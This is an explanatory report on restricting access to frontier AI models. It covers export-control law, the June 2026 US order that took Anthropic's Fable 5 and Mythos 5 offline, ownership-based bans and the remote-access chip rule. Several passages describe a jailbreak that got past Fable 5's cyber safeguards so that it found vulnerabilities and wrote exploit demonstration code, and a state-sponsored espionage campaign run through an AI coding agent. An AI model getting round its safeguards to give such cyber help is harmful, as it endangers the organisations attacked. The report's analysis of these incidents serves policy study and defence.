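# Restricting access to frontier AI models: one actor or all users, and what each choice signals

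## What an access restriction covers and how its scope is set

An access restriction on an AI model is a rule that keeps some people or organisations from using it. Such rules matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce these systems. One company or government can therefore decide whether a bank in France or a hospital in Brazil can use them.

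Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, closed its services to companies under Chinese control partly because Chinese law can compel them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, as it explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It also feared that they would use its models for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Cyberattacks have since become a third worry. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the tactical work.

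### Weights, hosted access and computing power

"Withholding a model" can mean several things, because there is more than one way to get the use of one.

A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Some models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights. A developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot take back downloaded copies, so a restriction on weights has to come before release to do much good.

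Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models on servers they control. Customers send requests through an app, or from a program through an interface called an API, and receive only the answers. Because every request passes through the provider, the provider can end access within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski add that when a government orders the cut-off, the customer usually has no contractual remedy.

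Hosted access also lets a provider withhold an ability from all users while still selling the rest of the model. Many providers do this with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and outputs and block those flagged as dangerous. Anthropic sold its Fable 5 model with strong safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found them too broad. The effectiveness of a classifier depends on how well it resists jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

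A control on weights alone would not affect customers who use a hosted model, because they never receive its weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that if the US government imposed such a control, it would shut out only the developer's employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Some of them might be the researchers needed to fix whatever had alarmed the government.

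Access to computing power is a step removed from access to a model. A company that cannot use someone else's model may try to train its own or run an open-weight one at scale. Either requires large numbers of advanced chips, which the company can buy or rent time on. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes "remote access" as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. This differs from hosted access to a model, though the two are easily confused. A company that rents chips decides what to run on them, whereas a company with hosted access gets only answers from the provider's model.

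A restriction can also cover buying but not renting. By the mid-2020s, US rules barred Chinese companies from buying top-end AI chips, but the law as enforced seemed to let them rent capacity on the same chips in data centres in neighbouring countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule in November 2026 to close that route.

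Each restriction leaves other ways to get access to AI models. A company that loses hosted access to an American model can download a Chinese one, and a company without chips can still pay for hosted access if someone will sell it. Whether a narrow restriction is worth imposing depends heavily on how good these substitutes are, which is an empirical question.

### The choices that fix a restriction's scope

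Whoever designs a restriction has to decide who loses access, and each possible answer requires the provider to know something different about its users.

| Who loses access | What the provider must know about a user |
|---|---|
| One named company, whether a rival developer or an ordinary customer | Which company stands behind the account |
| Everyone in a country | Where the user is |
| People of a given nationality | Citizenship, and often residence status |
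| Companies with a given parent | The chain of ownership above the customer |
| Everyone who has not passed vetting | The result of the vetting |
| Everyone | Nothing |

The restrictions are listed roughly from narrow to broad, but they don't get harder to enforce in that order. Shutting a model off for everyone is the easiest to enforce.

A restriction can also apply to only one company and still exclude many users. If a government orders a single developer to withdraw its models while competitors keep selling theirs, that developer's customers all over the world may lose access. It helps to distinguish the company that has to carry out a restriction from the users it excludes.

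A restriction can withhold a model's weights, the whole hosted model, some of its capabilities, or computing power. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a government might control particular outputs. Working instructions for a cyberattack, for example, could count as controlled information even if the model that wrote them is not controlled. This would in principle leave ordinary use unaffected, but it depends on filters that reliably catch the dangerous outputs.

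Who imposes the restriction also matters. A provider acts through its terms of service, which it can write and change as it likes, but they bind only its own customers, and a competitor may take the business. A state can bind every provider under its jurisdiction and punish those that disobey. A provider's restriction can also be formally voluntary but made at a government's request. The law firm Mayer Brown reports, in an analysis carried by Mondaq (2026), that in June 2026 a US developer released new models first to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to.

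The last element of scope is duration. A restriction may run until a fixed date, until the developer repairs a flaw, until an agency grants a licence, or until a court or a new government strikes it down. Some restrictions have no stated end, so excluded users don't know whether to wait or look for another supplier. It can also be unclear whether a restriction is still in force, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 as a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, with controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. Companies could not be sure which parts still applied in the meantime, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote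 Access* (2026).

### Stated and actual scope

A restriction's stated scope is the set of users it names. This can differ from its actual scope, which is the set of users who lose access.

Suppose a government orders a provider to cut off 40 of its customers, all companies headquartered in country A. The provider has no record of where its customers are headquartered, so it uses their billing addresses and blocks all 50 accounts that pay from country A. Thirty of these belong to targeted companies. The other 20 belong to local offices of companies headquartered elsewhere, which lose access even though the government didn't intend to restrict them. The remaining ten targets keep their access because they pay through subsidiaries abroad.

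The restriction in this example is both too broad and too narrow, and fixing one problem will often worsen the other. If the provider blocks every account with any link to country A, it will catch more of the ten targets but also more bystanders. Blocking only companies whose headquarters it has confirmed will let the bystanders keep their access, but more of the targets will keep theirs too.

A restriction's stated scope can differ widely from its actual scope. The AI Diffusion Rule was worldwide in its stated scope but had almost no actual scope because it wasn't enforced. By contrast, the US order of 12 June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 named only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

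### The tools of US export control

Most of the government restrictions at issue come from US export control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

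BIS's basic instrument is the licence requirement, under which an exporter must apply for permission before a transaction and BIS grants or refuses it. BIS seldom forbids a transaction outright, but a licence requirement can work as a light check or as a ban, depending on how BIS treats the applications.

"Export" here covers shipments and transmissions out of the country. It also covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. *What is a deemed export?*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines a foreign person as someone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a "protected individual" such as a refugee. The term also includes foreign governments and companies not organised to do business in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Guide to Foreign Person Deemed Export Licenses*.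 A German engineer on a work visa in California is thus a foreign person, but a Chinese citizen with a US green card is not. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by CustomsMobile. If the German engineer was born in Iran and later became a German citizen, the release counts as an export to Germany.

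An end-use control depends on what someone will do with an item, rather than on what the item is or where it is going. The same chip may need a licence for one data centre but not for another in the same city, because the two serve different customers. These controls usually apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so an exporter cannot protect itself simply by not asking.

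The headquarters test applies a rule to a company based on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS introduced the test for advanced chips in November 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* recounts, and confirmed in 2026 guidance that it applies even when the buyer itself is located elsewhere. The test covers a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary but not a French company's Shanghai office, although chips sent to that office would still be subject to the separate rules on shipments to China. Anthropic's 2025 terms set a similar rule by contract, excluding any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates.

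For chips, the relevant headquarters are those in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch count that puts China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries on the list. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose.

All of these can appear in published rules that apply to every exporter alike. BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular item by sending it an is-informed letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, and this speed appeals to the agency. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, shortly before it published general rules on chip exports to China. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023)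 said the drawback for businesses is that one company may get a letter while its competitor does not.

It is disputed whether any of this law applies to hosted access. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown says the industry has relied widely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked it. The bill had not become law by November, but by then the Commerce Department had already used an is-informed letter to restrict access to a running model, and BIS had moved to regulate rented computing power by rule.

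### The question in two parts

Part of the dispute over access restrictions is about whether a government or company can keep a restriction's actual scope close to its stated scope and stop the target from getting the same thing elsewhere. The rest is about how others interpret the restriction. Rivals, allies and other companies see whom it excludes and whom it spares, and infer what the government or company intends and what might happen to them next. They may find a broad restriction that hurts its own customers more convincing than a narrow one that does it little harm, because an action that harms whoever takes it is harder to fake.

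There are three competing positions on who an access restriction should cover. The first is to exclude named rivals, such as companies with headquarters in China, and leave everyone else's access unchanged. The second is to grade access, giving the most capable models or versions to trusted countries and vetted users and less to the rest. The third is to give all users the same terms, so that a model too dangerous for some customers is withheld from all of them until it is safe enough to release.

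## How an order about foreign nationals removed two models for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night no customer could use either. The US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, and the company shut them off for Americans as well. Most users did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

### Three weeks in June

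Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that look for and repair security flaws in their own software. Members had been using an earlier Mythos model since April, and about 200 firms had access by early June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

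Glasswing's membership had already caused friction with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

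The immediate trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models. The government then ran its own tests, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

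Most of what is known about the next day comes from people close to Anthropic. One said officials called at 1 pm Eastern and told the company to withdraw the models because of a national security threat they did not describe. The same person said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. Accounts of the 90-minute deadline differ slightly. Herrera and Nolan put it before the formal order, while the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) treats it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order.

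The order arrived at 5:21 pm in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get the government's permission before making either model available to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by 10 pm. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. They later resumed, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use the model. Mythos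 5, which had fewer safeguards, thus came back before Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the public. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which mentions no nationality checks. The letter of 26 June had left the restrictions on the model in place. Some accounts wrongly put its return much earlier. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026), dated 24 June, claims that Anthropic had restored it the week before with access controls based on nationality. The error matters because a return within a week, with foreigners screened out, would suggest that a provider can quickly limit this kind of restriction to its targets.

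### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The Commerce Department's order went beyond that small group to cover every foreign person in the world, and Anthropic carried it out by shutting off the models for everyone.

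The department may have had a practical reason for going beyond the countries it named, since intelligence services can work through people and companies elsewhere. But the wider scope made the order much harder to carry out precisely.

Timing was part of the difficulty, because an is-informed letter takes effect on receipt and left Anthropic no time to build a new check into its sign-up process. By contrast, the remote-access rule of November 2026 gave data centres that already served restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day.

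To block only the people the order covered, Anthropic also needed to know each user's citizenship and, for non-citizens, their immigration status, which providers usually don't have. Blocking connections from outside the United States would have stopped most users abroad, but foreign nationals inside the country would have kept access, including engineers on work visas and students at American universities. Asking for passports would not have been enough either, because the order did not cover permanent residents.

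Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its business customers made this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that companies build models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents, which send requests through the API. The person behind a request might be a foreign employee or contractor, so Anthropic could know that the customer was an American company without knowing whether answering the request would break the order.

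Anthropic could probably have identified foreign nationals only among its own staff, since employers normally check whether someone may work in the country. But Rozenshtein warned that excluding those employees could shut out people needed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic also risked prosecution if it let in a foreign national, but only some lost revenue and goodwill if it shut out an American. Suppose a service has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and a hurried nationality check catches 99% of the foreigners. Half a million would still get through. Even with a fairly accurate check, a company facing criminal penalties would have good reason to prefer a complete shutdown.

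Anthropic's claim that it could not separate users rests mainly on its own word, and the company had an interest in showing that the order was unworkable. The letter of 26 June gives the claim some support. By then the government was dealing with a short list of known organisations, and it still exempted their foreign employees instead of asking each organisation to keep them away from the model. The claim also covered only what Anthropic could do immediately, not what a provider could do with months to prepare.

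### Whether the law allowed the order

Mayer Brown (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick's letter relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

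There are doubts about how well either fits. Section 4817 also provides for an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), members of the House asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The department might argue that interim controls exist for cases too urgent to wait, but the urgency here depended on a jailbreak whose severity was disputed.

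Section 744.22 has a different problem. It covers a defined set of countries, while the order was not limited to particular countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter also failed to explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown, writing for Mondaq, is readier to accept that the danger was real. It argues that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

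A more basic objection to both grounds is that export controls apply to exports, and it is very unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it lets a foreigner use Fable 5.

The order works as written only if the model is something the regulations control. The EAR control "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights may well qualify, and the AI Diffusion Rule had controlled some weights. The June letter instead controlled the models themselves, which Mayer Brown believes the department had never done before. The letter also did not identify any item that someone would need the models to develop, produce or use.

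The user must also receive the controlled item. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code.

Under BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, services like this were not exports. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could, under those opinions, host software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Hosted access to an AI model fits that description closely. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

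The government could answer that AI models differ from other software because distillation lets people with access gradually acquire the technology without receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a machine translates into object code, the form computers run. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the chance that someone might distil a model should not make every answer it gives a controlled release. The analogy is persuasive when applied to ordinary users, who learn almost nothing about how the model works, but less so when applied to an account that sends millions of systematic queries to copy the model. The June order did not distinguish between the two.

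Opinions on the order's legal strength varied. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the export-control framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use was an export. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He thought the department was using powers that Congress had never designed for publicly available AI systems. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control on all models above a technical threshold, using a temporary classification that already exists in the EAR. Other developers would then at least know which models were covered.

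Congress could settle much of the argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House approved it by 369 votes to 22 (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate version (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025) has sponsors from both parties and went to the Banking Committee in December 2025. WilmerHale reported that the bill had not become law as of mid-November 2026. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

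BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. That is awkward for the Commerce Department, which acted in June as though it already had that power. The November rule narrowed BIS's old position on cloud services, but only for rented computing power, and left the status of hosted models unsettled.

The courts have not settled it either. On 23 June an Anthropic customer called Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in federal court in Washington. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* describes Legion as an American company that makes software for litigators and has some Canadian developers working from Canada. It would therefore have suffered even if Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreigners. Legion asked the court to strike down the order, arguing among other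 things that it exceeded the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a small company could not make up lost time in such a fast-moving field.

Fable 5 came back eight days later, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion. The suit therefore ended without a decision on whether hosted access is an export, and the next company to receive such a letter would have to argue the point from the beginning.

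### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic and the administration agreed that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards but disagreed about how much this mattered. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He called the order a reluctant last resort and said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

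Other reporting supports part of this. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. A source close to the company said Anthropic had immediately asked for details of the threat so it could fix the problem. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic could have offered a fix while refusing to withdraw the model.

Anthropic says that Amazon's method led Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The company then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, foreign users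 who lost Fable 5 could have got the same output from a Chinese model.

Anthropic had a stake in these tests, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Those researchers had no evident reason to flatter a company that their department had just restricted. On the government's side, Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the danger, and the House members who wrote to the department on 18 June were still asking about its technical evaluation.

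The replication tests show that the output in Amazon's report was unremarkable, but they do not fully resolve the government's worry. An official might still reason that safeguards which failed on a modest request could fail on a worse one, and that the underlying model could do much more than Amazon had gotten it to do.

Anthropic's reply depends on how it sets its classifiers. They block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and requests that could serve either attack or defence. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Some jailbreaks unlock only behaviour within this margin, which was never very dangerous. A more serious jailbreak might unlock a single harmful ability, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a whole class of them. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in the mildest category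 and said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that no provider could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks and that universal jailbreaks would probably appear in time. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. If that was the demand, no frontier model on the market could have met it.

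Anthropic's account of the specific finding in Amazon's report is the better supported of the two. The main reason for caution is that the government said it had run its own tests, and it may have found something more serious.

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no common measure of a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same thing.

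### The terms on which the models came back

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but worked with the government to train a new safety classifier to stop it. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it gives little indication of how well the safeguards would block a different one.

The classifier also refuses more harmless requests than the old one did, especially during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 users see a notice when this happens, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. This applies to Americans and foreigners alike. The government first restricted who could use the model, but later accepted a limit on what the model would do for anyone, which Anthropic could enforce without knowing a user's nationality.

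According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June records Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the partners could test both before release. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

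Anthropic wants regulation that applies these rules equally to all frontier developers. For now, only Anthropic has promised to follow them, although OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request a few days earlier. An executive order of 2 June stated that it created no mandatory licensing for AI models, but the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

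Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also gives no protection to Anthropic's customers, who had no say when the government imposed or lifted the controls. The firm advises companies that depend on a single model to make sure they can switch to another, and to write contracts that account for the government suddenly shutting a model down.

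## The case for excluding named rivals only

Someone who shares the Commerce Department's worry about Chinese and Russian military intelligence could still think the June order was a mistake, because it covered every foreigner in order to stop a few. On this view, the danger comes from particular governments and the companies that answer to them, so a restriction should exclude those as completely as possible without affecting a bank in France or a hospital in Brazil.

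The best-known version of this idea is "small yard, high fence", a phrase that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used for US technology controls on China. The yard holds the few technologies that matter most for military power, and the fence keeps rivals away from them. In an April 2023 speech at the Brookings Institution, Sullivan described the controls as tailored measures that covered a narrow slice of technology and a small number of countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. He rejected Beijing's charge that they were a technology blockade.

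Sullivan's policy was meant to cover few technologies and few countries. A restriction can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in the other. The June order, for instance, applied to only two models but to foreigners everywhere.

Supporters of narrow exclusion want to keep other customers partly for commercial and strategic reasons. When it announced its remote-access rule, BIS (2026) said the United States wants the whole world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, while keeping sensitive technology from those who would use it against US security. Shutting out a Brazilian hospital does nothing to protect US security and hinders the adoption of American technology, since the hospital may buy from a Chinese supplier instead.

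A headquarters test is also easier to apply than the June order because it depends only on the company that holds the account, not on each user's citizenship. Registrations, accounts and contracts usually show who owns a company, and a single check on an employer with 10,000 staff covers them all.

This argument assumes that a company's home government is a good guide to how dangerous the company is. Anthropic defends this assumption by citing the legal pressure Beijing can put on firms under Chinese control. It says these firms find that pressure hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their employees want, so an office in Singapore would be no safer than one in Beijing.

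### Anthropic's ownership rule

Until September 2025, Anthropic restricted access by location. Its terms of service barred use of its models in "unsupported regions", including China, but companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, and added the 50% threshold, which includes indirect ownership.

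Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 80% of a software firm in Germany. The German firm could use Claude under the old terms. Whether it can under the new ones depends on how one measures indirect ownership. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company 48% of the German firm, just short of the majority that would exclude it. If each stake is checked separately, there is a majority owner at both levels, and the firm would be excluded. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method.

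The firm might lose access either way, because majority ownership is only one example of the control that Anthropic prohibits. Anthropic could also exclude a 50-50 joint venture if it concluded that the Chinese partner was in charge. A company with Chinese ownership at or below 50% therefore can't be certain that it is allowed access.

The rule restricts access by company ownership, regardless of the user's nationality. A Chinese engineer at a French-owned company in Paris can use Claude at work, but a French engineer at a Chinese-owned company there cannot. The June order would have barred both engineers.

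Anthropic also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products that end up serving hostile militaries and intelligence services, or would use distillation to compete globally with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. The concern about competition makes the rule harder to defend purely as a security measure, since Anthropic would itself benefit from weaker competition.

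Still, the rule probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions, and says Anthropic was the first major US AI company to publicly exclude customers because of foreign ownership. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule was meant to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of the technology, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

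A company that gives up sales like this has an interest in a law that makes its competitors do the same. Anthropic used the same announcement to call for strong export controls to stop authoritarian countries from developing frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued publicly for technological sanctions on China, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised Silicon Valley. He therefore seems to have believed in the policy before it applied to his own customers.

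The ownership rule is imprecise in some respects. It excludes a video game studio in Helsinki if a Chinese company buys 51% of it, even though the studio does nothing of military interest. Anthropic might answer that it can't know in advance which subsidiaries Beijing will pressure. The rule also depends on Anthropic's list of unsupported regions, which reflects legal and regulatory risks as well as security ones. If Anthropic didn't support a country because of a problem with local law, the rule as written would also exclude the foreign subsidiaries of that country's companies.

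In other respects the rule covers too little. It applies to organisations that have owners, and would do little against the state-sponsored hackers whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed two months later. Such a group has no reason to open an account under a name that can be traced to its sponsor.

### How BIS draws the line for rented chips

BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test for chip sales in response to industry confusion after it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). The guidance made clear that Chinese subsidiaries abroad could not buy the chips without a licence, but they still seemed to be allowed to rent them.

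The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses this by adding section 744.24 to the EAR. BIS says the rule will "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on US chips (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). BIS's concerns include faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

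Under section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". The headquarters test, applied to Macau and Country Group D:5, determines which companies are restricted. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

TPP stands for total processing performance, which is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. It starts from the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second. Each of these is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in running a neural network. The formula is:

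TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

The 2 is there because each step contains two operations. The bit length reflects how precisely the chip represents numbers. Many chips run twice as fast when they use numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from appearing more powerful just because it works less precisely.

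Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989.5 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit. National Law Review has done the same calculation for newer hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
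|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low. With their servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The limit also stays fixed while chips improve, so a restricted company can rent fewer chips of each new generation before its supplier needs a licence.

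BIS counts the computing power that restricted companies can use, not the size of the data centre. An operator with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 to a Chinese company without reaching the limit. It is less clear what happens if two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 each. WilmerHale's description of the rule suggests adding the two rentals together, which would put the operator over the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit in terms of a single company, which would leave both customers under it.

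Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Dublin, and the operator runs the two sites as one system, the total is about 12.7 million.

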